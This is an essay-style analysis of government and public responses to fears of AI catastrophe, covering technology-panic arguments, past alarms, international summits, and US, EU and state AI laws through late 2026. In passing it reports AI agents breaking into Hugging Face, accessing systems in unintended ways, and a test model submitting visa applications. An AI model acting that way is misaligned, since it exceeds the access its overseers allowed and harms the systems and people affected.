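State legislators were already interested in regulating AI before ChatGPT existed. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 of them in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. 65 per cent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked whom they should listen to on AI policy, Democrats ranked academics and think tanks second out of seven groups on average, and Republicans ranked them third.

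The parties disagreed more about means. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight, and only 38 per cent favoured formal regulation, compared with 67 per cent of Democrats. Jacobson and colleagues then studied four sets of debates over state AI laws between 2019 and 2022, and identified four triggers that can make a new issue partisan.

1. **How people define the problem.** An Idaho bill dealt with software that assesses defendants before trial. Its sponsor first presented it as a remedy for racial bias, and met resistance. He then stressed transparency and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously.
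2. **Which policy tool they choose.** In 2019 both parties in Illinois supported making employers tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and get their consent. Two years later some Republicans opposed making certain employers report applicants' race and ethnicity.
3. **Who takes part.** When Colorado debated the use of AI in insurance pricing in 2021, insurers opposed the bill and civil rights and consumer groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines.
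4. **Which policy field the issue joins.** A year later Colorado restricted facial recognition in schools as well as by the police. Combining education with policing helped to keep the bill out of the usual quarrel over crime, and Republicans divided instead of opposing it together. Six academics also supported it.

Jacobson and colleagues call the deliberate search for a favourable field "subsystem shopping". They suspect that some early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted light rules to avoid heavier ones and Democrats accepted them as a first step. Their evidence is limited, since only about 2 per cent of legislators replied and the case studies cover only bills that became law, none of which dealt with catastrophe.

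Congress in 2026 fits their account fairly well. Newsweek rated its members on a scale from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Data centres belong to existing arguments about energy and the environment, whereas neither party has yet made AI catastrophe its own issue, and voters do not associate it with either party. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI. Democrats were still more alarmed than Republicans, with about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast.

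### Who moved first

Biden's warning to company heads in May 2023 came more than two months before the AI Policy Institute's July poll, so the poll cannot show that voters changed their views first. In an earlier study of 17 countries, which the accounting firm KPMG published in February 2023, 71 per cent of people thought AI regulation was necessary. But a general wish for rules does not explain why officials started to discuss extinction that spring. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the July poll showed "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", with ordinary people more cautious.

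American voters then became more worried while their government became less worried. The 7-point rise in the Fox News polls came between late 2023 and December 2025. During that time, Trump cancelled Biden's order and Vance mocked concern about safety. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent, including a majority of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The White House nevertheless published its hands-off framework on the survey's last day, and changed course only after Mythos.

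The public did move first on data centres. The issue seemed to help Democrats in state elections in November 2025, though no exit poll had yet measured its effect. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Abbott and other Republicans abruptly changed their positions as the backlash grew. Pressure from voters therefore explains the politics of data centres much better than it explains officials' fear of catastrophe.

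There is less evidence from Britain. In August 2023 Axios cited a survey in which 62 per cent of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI, but a single survey cannot show whether concern had risen before Downing Street spoke of existential threats that May. Successive governments also chose to fund state testing of frontier models ahead of such laws, a choice that is hard to attribute to public pressure.

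## The view that this is another technology panic

Some sceptics regard concern about AI catastrophe as a technology panic, in which the public and officials become more alarmed about a new technology than the evidence justifies. They think officials have come to share voters' unease about AI. That unease is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because people have also been uneasy about technologies that turned out to be harmless.

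### Appeals to fear

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has been making this case since long before ChatGPT. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), he argued that technology panics rest on appeals to fear with a common structure. Somebody describes a frightening situation, says it will happen unless the government intervenes, and concludes that the government must do so. One of his examples was the campaign against violent video games. Campaigners assumed that the games cause violence, which researchers dispute, and that all children react to them in the same way. They also ignored milder remedies, such as screening some games or teaching children about what they see.

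Panics also need what Thierer calls "threat inflation", a term he took from two foreign policy scholars. They use it for attempts by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". He thought pessimism about technology had many sources, including generational differences, the market for bad news and infighting between companies. In his view, panics divert attention from more serious risks and lead to calls for censorship. He would rather let people adapt to a technology by trial and error, with the help of education, than have governments regulate it in advance.

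Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) later applied the idea to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which describes how press coverage escalated. In February 2023 the New York Times put a columnist's disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot on its front page, and by June the cover of Time magazine read "The End of Humanity". They concede that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly. They object to quasi-religious language, constant references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and silence about the costs of those controls. Their leading example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in Time that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

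Official documents mostly lack the features of a technology panic. Much of the Bletchley Declaration is about the benefits of AI, and the directors of the British institute told Burnham that they were "highly uncertain". But the British government chose a man who had just published an essay about "God-like AI" to head its taskforce, so the rhetoric was not confined to newspapers.

### Castro on the Bletchley Declaration

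Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, thought the governments at Bletchley had given official approval to a speculative belief. In *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, written soon after the summit, he said that many leading researchers firmly rejected the doomsday scenarios. He expected the declaration to do damage by making politicians reluctant to fund advances in AI that they thought might cause a catastrophe. He argued that the United States had the most to lose, since most of the other signatories had no frontier AI companies to regulate. He also complained that no summit of similar standing had discussed how AI could improve health or education.

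Castro supported some safety work but disagreed with the reason governments gave for it. He accepted that AI needed some guardrails, and he wanted the new American institute to win international agreement on definitions and testing methods.

Castro overstated the declaration, which uses the word "catastrophic" but never "existential". He also criticised Vice-President Harris for warning of existential threats without caveat, but she had used her speech to argue that the term "existential" should cover everyday harms too. His prediction has not held up well in the United States, where the government cancelled its main order on AI safety less than fifteen months later. Castro might answer that this happened because politicians who shared his view took office.

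### Why panics recur

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, uses a four-stage cycle to try to explain why people keep having the same argument about new technologies. The cycle is named after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill for ever.

In the first stage, a technology spreads quickly and people start to worry about it. Americans owned 17 million radios in 1932 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben attributes such fears partly to technological determinism, the belief that technology transforms society and people can do little to steer it. Critics also tend to blame the new technology for an existing problem, such as violence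 among teenagers.

Politicians then take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. Defending children against an industry earns politicians headlines, and it can distract voters from harder problems such as inequality. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and Senator Estes Kefauver investigated them. Wertham's work helped bring about laws restricting comics, but teenage aggression remained a problem.

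In the third stage, scientists start again because they have no shared theory to carry over from the last technology. They first ask whether the new technology harms children in general, and only later ask which children it harms, which content is harmful, and whether troubled children are simply more drawn to it.

By then it is too late for their findings to guide policy. In the last stage, a newer technology arrives and people become alarmed about that instead. In Orben's account, the fears about radio and comics faded because people lost interest, not because evidence settled them.

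Orben writes that even if truly harmful technologies do not exist yet, it is "just a matter of time until they are" invented. She thinks the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a product is harmless, is too extreme. But she wants governments to make decisions before the evidence is complete, and then to monitor the results and correct their mistakes. Other sceptics have nonetheless drawn a comforting lesson from her work. ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast by an American technology think tank, introduced her by comparing the alarm over social media with old fears about books, bicycles and email.

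Official concern about AI only partly fits her cycle. Governments did turn to scientists, by commissioning Bengio's report and setting up testing institutes. But the British institute can compare each new model with its predecessors, so it does not have to start again each time. And after dipping in 2025, official attention returned to AI rather than moving on to a newer technology.

Orben notes that people who raise the alarm about a new medium usually fear for others, especially children, and seem to consider themselves immune. People who fear an AI catastrophe, by contrast, expect to be among its victims, and some of them helped build the technology.

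### Grey goo

The alarm over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter on the scale of molecules, is one of the closest precedents for the fear that machines will escape human control. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that they might spread out of control and consume the living world, which became known as the "grey goo" scenario. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote a widely read essay urging scientists to give up some lines of research in nanotechnology, genetics and robotics.

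Officials took the fear of self-replicating machines seriously enough to have it examined. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a study, and in 2004 they reported finding no evidence that such machines were feasible in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about ordinary nanoparticles, which might be toxic, and recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals. In the United States, a law of December 2003 authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years and called for a study of the technology's responsible development, including self-replicating machines. By 2004 Drexler himself was arguing that nanoscale manufacturing did not need machines that copied themselves.

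Nobody has built the machines that Drexler first described. The fear of toxicity was better founded. In 2008 researchers found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice. The European Union now requires cosmetics companies to label nanoparticle ingredients.

Grey goo caused alarm and never materialised, but it is a poor example of official panic because governments commissioned studies, paid for more research and regulated the lesser risk. It also differs from AI because the feared machines existed only on paper, whereas people can test frontier AI models, and those models are improving.

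### The year 2000 fault

The year 2000 computer fault was real, but people disagree about how much harm it would have done. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. People feared that banks, power grids and air traffic control would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments set up offices to press companies and public services to check their systems. Common estimates put the worldwide cost of repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion. American and Russian officers spent the New Year together in Colorado so that neither side would mistake a computer error for a missile attack.

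Very little happened. The Pentagon briefly could not process information from some of its spy satellites. In northern England, a computer error gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Many people concluded that it had all been a scare that enriched consultants.

Engineers who worked on the repairs reply that little happened because they had fixed the systems in time. They could set a computer's clock forward and watch programs fail, which is good evidence that the danger was real. But countries that had done much less, such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, also had few serious problems. This suggests that many organisations could have waited and mended less important systems when they failed. It doesn't prove that the repairs were unnecessary, because some of these countries depended less on computers and benefited from software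 that foreign suppliers had already repaired.

The most reasonable conclusion is that governments were right to insist on repairs to essential systems and that much of the other spending was wasteful. "False alarm" describes such a case poorly. The alarm over Mythos in April 2026 is similar in one respect, because British testers could show what the model could do before anyone used it in a serious attack.

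### From past alarms to this one

The sceptics argue that most past alarms about new technologies were false, and that concern about AI catastrophe, as another such alarm, is probably false too. Their argument starts from what statisticians call a base rate, here the share of past alarms that proved justified. That is a sensible starting point, but one should then adjust it for evidence about the particular case. If only one alarm in twenty is justified, and somebody finds evidence that is ten times as likely to appear when a danger is real as when it isn't, the chance that this alarm is justified rises from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent.

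Even the original 5 per cent chance would matter if the harm were mass death. People insure their houses against fire, which is much less likely. The base rate might show that a catastrophe is unlikely, but that does not mean governments should ignore the possibility.

The base rate of false alarms depends on which alarms are counted. It is high if the list consists of novels, bicycles, radio and comic books, and low if it consists of asbestos, leaded petrol and nuclear weapons. Sceptics would have to explain why AI belongs in the first group. Their usual reason is that the fears sound alike, but this is weak evidence about the technology itself. The historical record cannot show how often warnings of human extinction are right, because nobody would be alive to record one that had come true.

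Successful prevention also distorts the record, because a danger that was averted can later look like a false alarm. At Bletchley, a British minister compared advances in AI to the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer, and Castro objected to the comparison. The danger to the ozone layer was real, and governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals that caused it, yet some critics later put it on lists of environmental scares.

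### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner used those lists as the starting point for the most systematic test of the claim that governments often regulate imaginary dangers. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, they looked for cases in which governments had acted on a health or environmental risk that later proved not to exist. The agency's editors had asked industry representatives for such cases for an earlier volume, but received no suitable ones. For the new chapter, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, including people from industry and think tanks. They collected 88 alleged examples, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation.

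A case counted as a regulatory false alarm if regulators had acted to reduce a risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. The researchers relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national reviews, and used individual studies only where there was nothing better. Their full list of cases gives the following totals.

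| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

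The other three regulatory false alarms were food irradiation, a disease of maize and the American swine flu campaign of 1976. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and should not stop governments from taking precautions. They add that some industries have deliberately spread doubt about real risks, which may help explain why the lists of supposed scares are so long.

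The figures are less decisive than they look. The review first appeared as a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, published the same year, Cox (2007) called the idea of such a test excellent but objected that the criteria were questionable and labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". He had a point, since the list counts the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the American food regulator regards it as generally safe.

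The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents, but the researchers excluded it because no government restricted the vaccine. Grey goo would also be excluded, because they did not count a decision to study a risk as regulation. Thierer objects to panics as well as laws, so the definition leaves out some of the best examples for his argument.

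The review also cannot provide a base rate for warnings in general, because its 88 cases are all ones that somebody had already called false, and none is about software. It does show that lists of famous scares are unreliable. Critics had every reason to choose their most convincing examples, yet nearly a third of the cases turned out to be real risks.

### Experts and popular fears

Parents who worried about comics had no special knowledge of how reading affects behaviour, whereas Hinton and Bengio helped to invent the methods behind modern AI. Their warnings therefore deserve more weight than a newspaper headline. This only partly separates AI from earlier panics, because those had experts too. Preston was a paediatrician and Wertham a psychiatrist. Experts in one subject can be poor judges of another, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone an authority on whether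 societies would lose control of it.

Experts were also responsible for the swine flu vaccination campaign. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. It resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918 and 1919, and a major epidemic had followed every previous appearance of a new strain. The experts whom President Gerald Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

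Hansen and Tickner think that the decision was defensible given what scientists knew, but that officials paid too little attention to dissent. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this, although some members privately thought distribution would then take too long. Testing AI models and preparing emergency powers are similar precautions, since relatively little is lost if the danger proves imaginary. But they too would be of little use if the danger arrived faster than officials could act.

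Thierer's charge of threat inflation is strongest for 2023, when governments spoke of catastrophe before they had much evidence. Some events in 2026 also look like panic. Thierer says panics often involve a rush to judgement, and the American administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix or withdraw its models.

But the evidence now counts against him on cyberattack, which he used in 2013 as an example of an inflated threat. AI models have become much better at attacking computer systems, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, though no attack has yet matched the "digital Pearl Harbor" people were predicting then. The sceptics' case remains stronger on extinction, where officials still depend mainly on expert judgement about systems that nobody has built.

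## The view that official concern is shallow and gives way to competition

While Thierer and Castro think officials are too frightened of AI, other critics think they are hardly frightened at all. They say governments talk about catastrophe at summits, where doing so has few consequences, but base their decisions on economic growth and on keeping up with rival countries. In their view, governments will support a safety measure until it threatens to hold back their own companies, and then weaken it or let it lapse.

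The people who fear AI most hold the harshest version of this view. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the book's website, they wrote that by August 2025 governments had yet to produce "anything approaching a serious response". They thought politicians and the industry were each relying on the other, because policymakers they met in Washington often believed the companies had their systems under control, while people in the industry said regulation would fix the problem. They were scathing about the head of Google, who had called the risk "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as it rose.

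Yudkowsky and Soares seem to describe disbelief more than cynicism. One policy adviser they knew thought most of Congress did not believe AI companies that said they were working on superintelligence. A legislator who expects only better chatbots can put growth first without thinking he is risking anyone's life. Yudkowsky and Soares also set a very high standard, because they want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A government could copy the strictest law now in force anywhere and still fall far short of that.

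### France and Mistral

France changed its position on AI regulation more than a year before Donald Trump returned to office, so his return does not fully explain the loss of interest in AI safety. In 2022 it proposed that the AI Act should cover general-purpose models, but in November 2023, weeks after signing the Bletchley Declaration, it joined Germany and Italy in calling for self-regulation. The three governments wrote in a joint paper that they wanted European companies to carry their values into "the global race of AI".

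Kraus connects the French reversal with Mistral, a Paris start-up that raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been President Emmanuel Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs and was a founding member of Macron's party. He warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much. Strict rules for general-purpose models would have affected mostly American companies in 2022, but by late 2023 they would also have affected Mistral.

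This evidence is circumstantial. Macron had promoted start-ups since his election in 2017 and may not have needed much persuading, and much richer companies were also lobbying. Germany and Italy took the same position, so a single French firm cannot fully explain it. But the order of events fits the view well, because France stopped supporting binding rules when it gained an AI company that could compete.

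### Paris and the G7

Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. A week later, shares in Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips used to train AI, suffered record losses because a Chinese firm, DeepSeek, had released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. One influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

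The third international AI summit opened in Paris two weeks later. France, which had begun planning it well before Trump's election, called it the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. Macron, who chaired it with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced nearly €110 billion of private investment in French AI and called on the European Union to simplify its regulation. Ursula von der Leyen, who had quoted the statement about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023, launched a plan to invest €200 billion, including €20 billion for four sites where companies could train very large models.

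Ministers at the Seoul summit had planned to bring proposals on thresholds for severe risks to the Paris summit. Instead, the statement signed in Paris by 58 countries, including China and India, set out general principles on access, transparency, jobs and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Britain complained that the statement contained too little on global governance and national security.

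Britain's stated reason does not fit this view well, because Britain was asking for more attention to danger. It may also have wanted to avoid an open disagreement with Washington. Kraus thinks foreign leaders generally became more hesitant to promote AI policies that Trump disliked, at a time when he was threatening tariffs over other countries' digital rules. India hosted the next summit in Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, so "safety" did not return to the title.

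The G7 changed its tone even more plainly. In June 2025 its leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" that does not contain the word "safety". They worried mainly about the strain on electricity grids and about people being left out of "today's technological revolution". An annex explained how to help small businesses adopt AI. Less than two years earlier, the same governments had asked developers to test whether their models could help make biological weapons or copy themselves.

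There were other retreats in the first half of 2025. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and the Swedish prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act. Britain kept postponing its AI bill but published an AI Opportunities Action Plan. NATO planned to bring new technologies into service within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted that this meant some risk.

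Some of this decline would probably have happened without any race. Downs expected attention to fall once governments discovered what a problem would cost to fix, but he also expected the bodies they had created to survive. That happened with AI too. Several of the institutes kept testing models together, Bengio's team continued its report, and Britain and China held their first official dialogue on AI. Kraus regards such work as an exception to the trend, but a government would keep doing it if it still believed in the danger and had only lost interest in making speeches about it.

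### Renaming the institutes

Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025, but they meant different things by it. When the British body became the AI Security Institute in February, it announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. It kept its work on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so it became more concentrated on catastrophic risk. The government continued to fund it generously.

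The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is a job for trade negotiators, not model testers. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently to comply with Trump's order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

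The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a struggling U.S. institute. The institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although most of the companies whose models it tests are American. In April 2026, the month when Mythos alarmed officials in Washington, the administration hired a director for the institute and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the post permanently since.

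The institute also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress results that embarrass the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the institute more money.

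The $10 million probably understates what the American government spends on examining frontier AI. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave a central part of the work to security agencies instead of the civilian institute. Such agencies rarely publish their budgets or results, so outsiders cannot tell how much their work makes up for the institute's weakness.

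### The September accord

In September 2026, with the attack on Hugging Face still in the news, Trump chose to let the companies supervise themselves. On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, along with Greg Brockman for OpenAI, signed an agreement at the White House. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), though Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

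The companies promised to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended. They also promised to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. OpenAI's agents had done that in July, so the accord addressed the right problem, but it has no legal force. Trump himself called it "morally binding", and he had several times called warnings about AI a "hoax".

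The companies that made similar promises to Biden in 2023 expected regulations to eventually replace those promises. Trump has ruled out federal regulation, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes, even though some of the companies had recently asked for it.

The accord has since become more specific. At a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* also reports that they "will aim" to have an independent committee of each signatory's board review compliance by the same date. A month before the meeting, the Associated Press found that the administration still had not said how it would monitor the accord.

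### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and told it to keep America the world leader in the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, giving it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case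 involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. They did not discuss new laws or rules at that first meeting.

At a conference in California on 4 November, Michael said he wanted a framework that would give Americans confidence in the companies, because the alternative was "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry", as Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports. Cédric O had said much the same about Mistral three years earlier. Michael's remark is strong evidence for the view, because he was one of the officials in charge of the risk and he presented his work partly as a way to head off legislation. That autumn the Justice Department set up its own task force, whose tasks include advising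 on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Yet the administration's actions in 2026 were sometimes stronger than its words, the opposite of what these critics would expect. Lutnick's export controls in June took Anthropic's two most capable models off the market. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the government's review of new models was then "voluntary" in name only and was turning into a licensing system.

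In mid-October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models, so it was unclear which models were covered. Officials with this much discretion can act quickly when alarmed, but they can also single out a company they dislike, or stop reviewing models altogether, without repealing anything.

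### Rivalry with China

American officials who oppose regulation usually say it would help China. The argument has had some effect. Trump gave it as his reason for dropping the stricter version of his order on model reviews, though Lawfare reports that he cancelled the signing after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders.

The United States and China have discussed the danger despite their rivalry. Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to limit the use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, and their officials met in Geneva to talk about AI risks. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

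This counts against the idea that concern always gives way to competition, since governments that cared only about competing would have little reason to tell each other about accidents. But they agreed only to talk, as they had at Bletchley, and neither committed to slowing down or restricting its own companies.

American chip policy suggests that caution can give way for reasons other than competition with China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are powerful enough to train advanced AI, to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for this for months. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records cited by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China.

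A government determined above all to beat China would not have offered it the means to catch up. In this case commercial interests seem to have outweighed the rivalry. The critics might more accurately say that concern about catastrophe gives way to the interests of large companies, which only sometimes coincide with winning the race.

### Duties that became law

Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have nevertheless imposed binding duties on frontier AI companies. The strongest are in the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required the makers of the largest general-purpose models to meet duties on risk, incidents and security, although they have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

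Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, and fine a large maker up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the state's first attempt to regulate the largest AI models. The bill, which OpenAI had opposed, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required developers to be able to shut them down. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. But he also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against holding back innovation.

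A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's cancelled order. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

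New York's RAISE Act will apply similar duties to much the same companies from 1 January 2027. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois went further in one respect with SB 315, which will require yearly independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*.

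The state penalties are small for companies of this size. OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue in 2025. On a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, 300 times what California can seek for a violation. California's law also lets a company write its own framework and does not require permission to release a model. Much therefore depends on how strictly the state enforces the law. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's enforcement choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

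Even so, these laws are hard to explain if concern about catastrophe is only talk. California passed one although it has more AI companies to lose than almost anywhere else.

### Which rules survived

European leaders were still divided over how to balance growth and safety in September 2026, when von der Leyen gathered senior officials outside Brussels to prepare her annual speech. Satariano and Kang report in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* that the EU's new AI chief, who also chairs the German industrial company Siemens, described how Europe could profit from AI, while others raised safety concerns.

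By then the Union had already postponed a large part of the AI Act. Companies that use AI for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, were due to face strict duties from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July moved those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Business complaints about cost and competitiveness were a major reason for the delay. But contrary to what one would expect from the critics' view, the Union postponed protection against everyday harms while keeping in force the duties on frontier models, which are meant to guard against catastrophes.

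In the United States, opponents of regulation tried to remove the state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal law to replace them. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, supported a moratorium even though he had signed a major AI law the year before. The Senate rejected the measure 99 to 1. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In a framework published in March, the White House asked Congress to override those laws without creating any new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

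Congress has not done so, and none of the three main frontier AI bills now under discussion would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift. Competitive pressure has delayed or weakened many proposals and helped prevent a federal law, but it has been much less effective against frontier AI duties that a legislature had already passed. The most important American duty to disappear was the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order, which no legislature had passed.

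## Nuclear technology: state control first, safety regulation later

Competition also shaped how governments handled nuclear technology, although the danger was clear by 1945. The United States made the technology a state monopoly in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, because officials knew what the bombs could do and feared that rivals would build them. But it had no separate agency for reactor safety until 1975. Officials tightened the rules for power stations over several decades, in response to experts, protesters and eventually accidents.

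### Szilárd's warnings

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, was in London in 1933 when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He reasoned that if some element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, each of those could set off another atom, and the reaction might grow fast enough to make a bomb. He applied for a British patent in 1934 and got the Patent Office to withhold it from publication.

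Katja Grace studied whether Szilárd deserved his reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and successfully reducing the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published her study, reported in its summary, *New report* (2015), that he predicted well but had mixed success in reducing the danger. His patent, for example, neither kept the technology secret nor drew the military's attention to it.

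The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks it would have been reasonable to ignore the patent. He points out on his blog, Restricted Data, that it describes neither a bomb nor a working reactor. Szilárd did not know which element would release the extra neutrons, and parts of his scheme needed particles that nobody had shown to exist. An official who read the patent in 1934 could not easily have distinguished Szilárd from a crank. Officials who heard about superintelligence before ChatGPT had much the same difficulty.

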